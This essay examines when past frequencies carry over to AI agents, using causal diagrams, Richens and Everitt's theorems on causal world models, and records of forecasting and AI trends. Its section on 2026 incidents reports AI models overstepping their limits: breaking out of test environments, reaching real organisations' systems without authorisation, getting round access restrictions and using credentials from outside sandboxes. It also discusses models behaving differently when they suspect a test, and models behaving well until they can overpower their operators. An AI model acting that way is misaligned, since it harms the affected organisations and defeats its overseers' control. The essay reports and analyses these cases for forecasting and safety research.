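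The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse does best by going right, which gets it the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time.

An ordinary causal diagram of this has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a node for the mechanism behind each variable: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. Arrows run from the ice and cheese mechanisms to the decision rule, whereas a system without agents has no arrows between mechanisms. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse finds out, the mouse will start going left.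 It would also start going left if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

A researcher decides whether to draw such an arrow by changing one mechanism, holding the others fixed and checking whether the decision rule changes. A similar test distinguishes an agent's goals from its means of reaching them. The mouse's position matters to it only as a means to the cheese, so if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the ice would no longer affect its decisions.

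The mouse has to find out about a change before it can adapt. If someone moves the cheese for a single trial without warning, the mouse will go right as usual. An agent's past behaviour may therefore carry over to a changed setting if the agent doesn't know about the change.

The definition gives less obvious answers for some machines. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would go on operating it as before, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't, because it stays fixed after training.

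Developers normally also fix a language model's internal settings after training. But during a task, a model can read that a tool has stopped working or a rule has changed, and then act differently. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans clearly count as agents, and that we can easily tell them in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. By the same standard, an AI system that responds sensibly to such news is an agent, at least for the kinds of change it can respond to.

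### How a change elsewhere reaches an agent's decisions

Researchers who use causal diagrams often assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. For example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical relationship between altitude and temperature is the same in all of them. Kenton and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, because the rule responds to changes in other mechanisms.

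They don't discuss selection nodes, which mark mechanisms that may differ between two settings. But their argument seems to imply that if a selection node points to something that affects which action is best for an agent, a forecaster should usually add another node pointing to the agent's decision. For example, if the cheese is usually on the left in a second room, both the cheese's location and the mouse's decision need a node, because the mouse's choices will differ there too.

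A difference matters to an agent's decision only if knowing about it would help the agent beyond what it already observes. A delivery robot that checks the weather each morning doesn't need to know how often it rains, so a difference in rainfall alone gives it no reason to change its rule.

It is also easy to overlook something that a system's behaviour depends on. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content. Earlier researchers had proposed training it to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift people's opinions. But if developers built that model from past users' clicks, it would reflect how content changes people's opinions, and so the system's choices would depend on this too. An ordinary diagram of the system looks the same whether or not developers built the model this way. A forecaster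 relying on the diagram might therefore wrongly assume that the system would make the same recommendations in a country where people change their minds more easily.

### A robot at a new site

Suppose a delivery robot takes route A on dry days, when 1% of its trips end in an accident, and route B on wet days, when 3% do. At its first site, 20% of days are wet, so the accident rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%. At a second site, 60% of days are wet. If the robot follows fixed instructions, we can reweight its accident rates by the second site's weather and predict a rate of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.2%. The prediction will be correct if each route is as safe at the new site as it was at the old one.

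Another robot has the same record but plans its own routes. If the new site differs only in its weather, reweighting works for this robot too. But suppose the new site also has a covered passage, route C, and the planning robot takes it whenever it rains. Its accident rate then depends on how safe the passage is, and neither robot has used it before.

| | Fixed robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
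| First site | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Second site, no passage | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Second site, 0.5% of trips through the passage end in an accident | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Second site, 10% of trips through the passage end in an accident | 2.2% | 6.4% |

The robot might choose the dangerous passage to save time, or because it misjudges the risk. If we knew nothing about the passage, we could say only that the accident rate would be between 0.4% and 60.4%.

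The record is incomplete even for the old routes. Neither robot ever took route A in the rain, so we don't know what would happen if the planning robot chose to.

The two robots have identical histories at the first site, so we couldn't tell them apart by analysing their trips there, however long the record. We would have to look at how they work, or change the consequences of their actions, for instance by blocking a route, and see which one adapted.

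### When an agent keeps an outcome steady

The ability to adapt can also make a frequency carry over when it otherwise would not. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it's on the left 90% of the time. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would now reach the cheese only 30% of the time. A real mouse that learns of the change will switch from always going right to always going left, and will still get the cheese 70% of the time.

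The planning robot could also keep its accident rate steady by changing its speed. Suppose the second site has no passage, and its floor is so slippery that 10% of wet trips on route B would end in an accident at normal speed. The fixed robot's accident rate would be 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%. If the planning robot slowed down in the rain until only about 1.7% of those trips ended in an accident, its overall rate would still be 1.4%. A forecaster would then find no change in the robot's accident rate, even though its speeds had changed a great deal.

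The results an agent aims for may therefore be more invariant than the methods it uses. A firm, for example, may change its prices every week and still make a steady profit. A forecaster using an agent's record should probably rely more on how often it achieved its aim than on how often it used a particular method.

This helps only if the forecaster is predicting an outcome that the agent is pursuing. A robot that aims only to arrive on time might respond to a slippery floor by taking more risks, which would keep its delivery times the same but make accidents more common.

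The agent must also be able to adapt. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that this requires causal knowledge. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. Their first theorem covers an agent that has no regret after any of a large set of changes to its environment. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, someone who saw only this agent's choices could work out the causes of everything that affects its success, and how strong they are. The agent must therefore have learned a causal model, in the sense that its policy contains this information.

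A version of the robot example shows how choices can reveal causes. Suppose the robot has to pick a route before it knows the weather. Route B leads to an accident on 3% of trips in any weather, and route A on 1% of dry trips. We tell the robot that rain is more and more likely, and it switches from A to B when the chance of rain passes 25%. If it always picks the safer route, the two must be equally safe at that point. We can then calculate route A's accident rate in the rain, a, without observing any rainy trips on that route: 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × a = 3%, so a is 9%.

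Real agents make mistakes, so the second theorem allows a regret of up to δ. An observer can then recover an approximate causal model, which may omit some weak causal connections and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, the third theorem shows that an agent with a good enough causal model has what it needs to make good decisions after such changes.

Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. The doctor must judge how much danger each patient is in but can't learn by making random decisions and watching what happens. To do well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well would also need to know this.

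The theorems assume that an agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, so less follows from them about an agent that copes with only a few. They also cover only decisions, such as a diagnosis, that do not alter the relevant parts of the environment. The mouse's choice changes its position, so the theorems do not apply to that choice, though Richens and Everitt expect the results can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many different goals, but finds that an agent concerned only with the next step may not need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that work to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to outcomes that involve chance.

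These results mean that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt reliably to a new setting. If a system has learned only from records of which patients had a fever and which had a disease, it usually can't tell whether the disease causes the fever, so it has no reliable way to adjust when the disease becomes rarer. A forecaster who relies on an agent to keep an outcome steady is therefore assuming that the agent understands the target setting, and may be unable to check this. The problem resembles the extrapolator's circle, although a capable agent may be able to investigate the new setting itself.

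The third theorem also implies that an agent can use the same causal model to pursue any goal in that environment. Evidence that a system copes well with change is therefore evidence of its competence, but does not show that the system will use that competence as its operators want.

### The incidents of 2026

The record of containing harm depends partly on the assumption that a device does only what its operators start it doing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure led the company, which makes the Claude models, to review its own security tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised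 access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident that the review missed. The incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

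The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This is almost 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review, but the two figures measure slightly different things, and most runs in that review were not supposed to have internet access. In both cases the testers had also switched off the security safeguards that come with released models, so neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use.

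*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the latest four as critical, and it took months to discover or disclose them. Published counts are likely to be too low. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes a case that Reuters, not OpenAI, made public. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, though that number doesn't show how many were serious.

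The severity varied widely. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour in the British test severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a group of cases that had minimal impact, including some that involved US government websites. In several of the cases in this group, Claude had found a way around a restriction on what it could reach.

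People started all these test runs, but nobody had asked for the actions that caused the trouble, so the premise is false as it stands. It is arguably not quite true of boilers either, since nobody asks a boiler to explode, but an agent differs from a boiler because it may look for another way to finish its task when it meets an obstacle, as the robot did with its new route. A barrier's record of stopping ordinary software is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an agent, and closing one gap may lead the agent to try another.

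Human error played a part too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites a failure of operational security as well as two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Operational security failures are familiar from earlier technologies, and people know how to correct them. For example, the British institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

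The incidents also show that people can be slow to notice harm. A delay of seven months is long for a system that can act in seconds. The companies did have transcripts they could search afterwards, which investigators of a boiler explosion never had. But transcripts help only if someone searches them, and Anthropic began its review only after another company's disclosure. The harm disclosed so far has been limited enough for people to respond, but that may be partly because of limits on what the models could do at the time.

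### From tests to ordinary use

Developers also test for misbehaviour deliberately. One test places a model in a weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files and networks it can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. Using the older model's rate to predict the newer model's would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 12.

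A model's tendency to misbehave is itself a mechanism, and developers can change it from one version to the next. As in Kenton and colleagues' point about thermostats, Mythos 5 did not adapt, but its developers and their training process may have. That gives some support to the view that people correct harmful technologies. It also means that a frequency measured on one model should not be applied to the next without further evidence.

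The result also depends on the set-up. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. The scenarios were meant to be tempting, so these rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary work. The rates are better suited to comparing models or precautions.

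Models also often suspect they are being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 90% of test cases but only 10% of real ones, it will misbehave in 3.8% of cases in testing (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%) and 18.2% in real use (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20%).

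These numbers are invented, and the bias could be in the opposite direction. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take actions it would otherwise avoid, because it thinks nobody will be harmed. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models this. Reweighting test cases by the model's suspicion could correct the estimate in principle, but a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the few test cases in which it suspects nothing may not resemble real use.

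### Three views of the historical record

*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI does not belong in the same reference class as electricity, because earlier technologies complemented human thinking, whereas AI emulates it and can act on the world with little human input. It also objects that if failed predictions of radical change always led us to expect continuity, we could never expect a change greater than those we had already seen. The essay grants that AI may spread as slowly as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI itself.

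One of its examples concerns whether people will stay in control. The chess champion Garry Kasparov claimed that a human and a computer working as a team, an approach he promoted, could beat the best computer alone. By around 2013, according to the essay, the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and attribute it to the limits of human speed. They think that in many other fields people are already close to the best possible performance. The essay replies that human methods of predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy before an AI system reached about 90%. Such cases suggest that owners may lose a practical reason to keep people involved, though this doesn't show that they will remove them, especially where the law or an insurer requires a person to be responsible.

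Narayanan and Kapoor think the record still applies because people will keep control of AI. In the passages that the essay quotes, they reject the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future, and they expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. The response to the 2026 incidents gives this view some support, since people could still decide which tests to run and with what access. But the incidents are also evidence against assuming that the ability to decide whether to start a system guarantees control over what it does once it is running.

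A third position is that the answer depends on which base rate we use. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) accepts that AI will spread slowly. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital that uses more than 250 AI models, now has 55% more radiologists than it did then. The article doubts, however, that AI behaves in the understandable ways of earlier technologies. Its example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for about a day in May 2025 brought up a debunked claim about South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. An engineer's mistake in the chatbot's hidden instructions may have caused this. The episode was strange but visible and short, so it is better evidence that AI is hard to predict than that it is hard to contain.

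This third position seems the most defensible, because the historical patterns had different causes. Making a system an agent doesn't by itself remove the causes of slow adoption, but containing harm depended much more than slow adoption did on devices staying within the limits people set. The 2026 incidents therefore give more reason to doubt the base rate for contained harm than the one for slow adoption.

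### Employees, companies and animals

If earlier machines are a poor reference class for AI agents, we could instead look at the record of other agents, such as employees, companies and animals, which all adapt to the consequences of what they do. But they adapt in different ways, and different things limit their behaviour, so we need to ask which of those causes an AI agent shares.

Employees, like AI agents, can be given a task in words and told when circumstances change. This is why Richens and Everitt's doctor can work in an unfamiliar ward, provided the doctor already knows enough medicine. The record of how well professionals cope with a move may therefore be some guide to how well an AI system with similar causal knowledge would cope. Their record of honesty is harder to apply to AI systems. Most employees don't steal from their employer, but fear of dismissal, concern for their reputation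 and ordinary decency all help to explain that. In the Kenyan trial of contract teachers, the programme seems to have worked only where teachers believed that their jobs depended on how well they taught. The threat of shutdown would affect an AI system as fear of dismissal affects employees only if the system's choices depended on that threat, and training might produce good conduct in some other way.

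Companies are probably a better reference class for predicting how agents respond to rules. The firm in Kenton and colleagues' example changes its price when its customers change, and firms also change their methods when a government taxes or bans a method they use. A regulator who has watched firms find loopholes would not be surprised if an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. But a company acts through people, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or report a crime. If AI agents do the work, those checks may be missing, and predictions based on how much harm companies have caused could underestimate the harm from agents.

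Animals are useful for thinking about systems that learn by trial and error. A mouse can't be told that its food has moved, so its behaviour changes only after it has experienced the new arrangement. A system that needs retraining before it can adapt is similar. However, the record of keeping animals in cages is a poor guide to containing AI agents. A cage works because the animal can't understand the lock, but some of the models in the 2026 incidents got out by finding a previously unknown software flaw.

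No single reference class fits every question, so the class should be chosen by the cause that matters most for the forecast. Even a well-chosen class can give the right average frequency but miss the chance that many cases fail together. Suppose that each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, and that their decisions are independent. We should expect one leak a year, and the chance that all 100 employees leak is practically zero. Now suppose that 100 copies of one AI model do the same jobs, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes every copy leak and a 99% chance that none does. The expected number of leaks is still one a year, but the chance of 100 leaks in the same year is now 1%.

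## Weighing a past frequency against a causal argument

A forecaster may suspect that AI agents lack one of the causes behind a reassuring record, without being sure. They don't have to choose between trusting the record and throwing it out, because they can give each possibility a weight. Let f be the past frequency of the outcome, c the forecaster's credence that the new case shares the causal structure behind it, and g the probability of the outcome if it does not. Then:

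probability = c·f + (1 − c)·g

Suppose 1% of past cases led to some serious harm, and the forecaster is 90% sure that the same causes operate in the new case. The forecast then depends on g, the probability of harm if they don't.

| Probability of harm if the structure differs (g) | Part due to the record | Part due to the doubt | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
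| 50% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

Anyone who uses the 1% as a forecast assumes either that c is 100% or that g equals f. With c at 90% and g at 20%, the forecast is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the 10% doubt. More research on the past would hardly change the forecast. If the true past frequency were 0.5%, the forecast would fall only to about 2.5%, whereas lowering c to 80% would raise it to 4.8%.

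The doubt matters less when the outcome is common. If f is 60% and c is 90%, the forecast must lie between 54% and 64%, whatever g is. If f is 1%, with the same c, the forecast could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, a twelvefold range. Doubts about causes therefore matter most when base rates are used to reassure people about rare disasters.

The formula doesn't give a value for g, and the old record can't either, because g applies only where the record does not. A value of 50%, even if meant to express ignorance, is a strong claim about most disasters, and three mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a probability of 50%. A change in causes can also lower the risk, as it did for the planning robot that found a safe passage and had fewer accidents than its record suggested.

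The forecaster can narrow the range for g by looking for a second record. Suppose the forecaster is 70% sure that, if AI agents differ from earlier machines, they share the relevant causes with companies, and that companies caused this harm in 10% of cases. That puts g between 7% and 37%, and the forecast between 1.6% and 4.6%. The forecaster then needs pure judgement only to choose a figure within that three-point range.

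The credence c is also a judgement, and it shrinks quickly if several mechanisms must all be the same, for the same reason that doubts multiply in Cartwright's effectiveness argument. If two settings share only some mechanisms, the forecaster can add a term for each possibility, but I doubt many forecasters could defend more than three or four terms.

### Why frequencies can beat detailed plans

The formula does not favour causal arguments over frequencies, and people who trust their own causal story often predict badly. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how long they thought it would take to finish a draft. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox,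 a curriculum expert on the team, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

Suppose a member had thought there was a 20% chance that this team was unlike all the others and, if it was, a 90% chance that it would finish within three years. No team Fox knew of had finished that quickly, so f is roughly zero, and the forecast would have been 0.2 × 90% = 18%. Members would have had to be fairly sure that their team was an exception to think an early finish likely, and Fox's comparison gave them no reason to believe it was.

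Public works show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Adding 45% to every railway budget in the sample would have made the estimates right on average, without any knowledge of the individual designs.

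Neither Fox nor Flyvbjerg's team had a full model of why projects overrun, but they didn't need one, because a count of outcomes includes the effects of causes that nobody has listed. A plan sets out the steps by which a project should succeed and leaves out problems such as illness, quarrels, a new minister or soft ground. Each of these is unlikely, but a long project offers many chances for something to go wrong, and surprises rarely make a project much cheaper. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suspected many promoters of deliberately giving low estimates, since projects that look cheap are easier to get approved. If such causes recur in roughly the same mix, the frequency reflects their combined effect.

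These cases fit the rule that a frequency carries over only when its causes do, because the causes were stable and shared across projects, even though nobody had identified them all. If a government made promoters pay for overruns, one important cause might weaken, and 45% might become too high. A causal argument should count against a frequency when it identifies such a change in something the past cases had in common. The curriculum team's detailed plan was presumably not such a change, since the teams that took ten years would have had detailed plans too.

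### When "AI is different" is only an excuse

Anyone who dislikes a base rate can find some difference between the new case and the old ones. Kahneman's colleagues could have mentioned their talent, and a railway promoter could mention a new tunnelling machine. This is especially easy with AI, because a forecaster can imagine a future system capable enough to overcome whatever obstacle slowed earlier technologies. If today's systems fail, the forecaster can reply that they are not capable enough yet. No observation could then count against the claim, and people who agree on every fact can give estimates that differ by a factor of fifty.

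This is a good objection to claims of that kind, but it does not justify returning to the base rate. Someone who treats AI as one more technology has also chosen a reference class, so they face the reference class problem too. They assume that AI shares the causes that produced the past frequency, which needs as much support as the claim that AI does not share them.

A claim that AI is different becomes testable when the person making it specifies which mechanism has changed, which base rate depended on it, and what early observation would count against the claim. Two claims from the history of technology meet this standard, but a vaguer one does not.

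| What has changed | Base rate affected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that meets a barrier may look for another route | How often people contained harm | In a year of closely monitored use, agents stop at barriers about as reliably as ordinary software |
| AI can do the reorganising that people used to do | How long technologies took to raise output | AI gets much better at programming, but people still have to steer or contribute to almost nine in ten code changes |
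| AI is more intelligent than any earlier technology | All of them | Nothing specified |

Naming the base rate stops an exemption from spreading, for example from the record of containing harm to the record of slow adoption.

The early observation has to be more likely if one side is right than if the other is. The forecaster began with c at 90%, f at 1% and g at 20%, which gave a forecast of 2.9%. Suppose a certain warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing within a year if the mechanism has changed, and a 30% chance if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign would lower c to 77% and raise the forecast to 5.3%. A year without it would raise c to 97% and lower the forecast to 1.6%. Even an alarming sign should not change the forecast if it is equally likely either way.

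Some claims can't be tested by an early observation. Someone might argue that AI systems will behave well until they are able to overpower their operators, and then stop. Good behaviour today is equally consistent with that claim and its opposite. The claim could still be true, and if the harm were severe, it would be a mistake to dismiss it for being hard to test. But its weight in the forecast depends entirely on the argument for it, and a mistaken argument can feel convincing to the people making it, as the curriculum team's did.

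### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18.

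| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

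The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, and Live Science described the computer-checked proof that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Todd had given a solution by the end of 2027 a 7% chance.

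Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. We would expect this split between the economy and the benchmarks if the causes of slow diffusion still operate while the pace of AI research depends on other things. A forecaster who based both kinds of prediction on the same general history of technology would have done well on the economy and badly on the benchmarks.

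Todd explains his errors by noting that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or the older one would return. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two. This is the mixture formula with c near 50%, and it was reasonable given what he knew. But when the forecast is a quantity and not a probability, averaging can give a misleading result. If the old trend leads to a score of 20% and the new one to 90%, the average is 55%, a score that neither trend would produce. Reporting both scores and the weight on each would be more informative.

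He had also misread the trend's shape. If the score doubles in each period, rising from 2% to 4% takes one period, just as rising from 10% to 20% does, but he had treated it as more like rising from 10% to 12%. Forecasting from AI's own record therefore still requires choosing a curve, and the same early points can support very different forecasts.

Todd's results suggest that a detailed story can forecast well, even though the curriculum team's did not. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes very rapid progress step by step, was among the most accurate forecasts he examined, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. But all these forecasts cover the same 18 months, so one surprise, that the faster trend lasted, could account for most of the misses, much as one shared flaw could make 100 copies of a model fail together. We also can't tell from a forecast that was too slow how the forecaster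 arrived at it. Some superforecasters may have relied on the history of technology, and others on AI's older trend or on a causal argument that was wrong.

### A break in AI's own trend

If general history was too slow a guide to AI's abilities, we might extrapolate from AI's own record instead. A measurement OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how that can also fail.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The usual measure of performance at this stage is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It is the average, over all the tokens in some test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% probability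 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave the right token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the break and at a rate of about 17% a year after it. METR's range for the multiple is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

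Theory did not predict this. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the well-established finding that loss falls as a power law when developers increase computing power, data and model size. If ten times the computing power cuts the loss by a tenth, it falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and then from 0.90 to 0.81. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by a little less, so with steady growth in computing power, progress should gradually slow. Someone who extrapolated OpenAI's curve in January 2026, or adjusted it slightly for such a slowdown, would have been badly wrong.

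The break was much less remarkable by the standards of general history. At the new rate, progress that used to take five years takes about nine months. AI Impacts counted a large jump only when a trend got a century ahead of its earlier pace, so the rarity of such jumps is compatible with what happened to the loss. The low base rate for jumps therefore gives little support to a forecast that growth will stay steady.

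AI trends had also changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested this by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

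These breaks came at different times because loss and capability are different quantities. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Loss does not depend on that stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Conversely, Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. METR's finding therefore does not show that AI is improving seven times as fast.

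We also can't tell from the curve what caused the break. AI systems may now be speeding up the research that produces their successors, in which case the faster pace could continue or increase. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had been unused. On that account, the fast pace should end when OpenAI has caught up. Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the curve's shape.

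nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, observes that the 2024 acceleration in capabilities was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. People credit reasoning models for OpenAI's acceleration and coding agents for Anthropic's. But if each company roughly doubled its pace once, Anthropic may have just adopted the same training methods later. Both explanations fit the same data, as two did for language skills in Los Angeles and New York, and more data of the same kind may not show which is right.

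Experiments can separate the causes of a trend by changing one at a time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. A trend line would have shown only the combined progress. The result can't explain the 2026 break, because their models were far smaller than commercial ones and their data end in 2025. But a company could run the same kind of test on its own models.

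Without such a test, outsiders can still compare the explanations' predictions. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly, even as its AI systems take on more of the research. A sharp slowdown would count against the view that AI is driving the acceleration. A continued rapid fall would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might also be using much more computing power.
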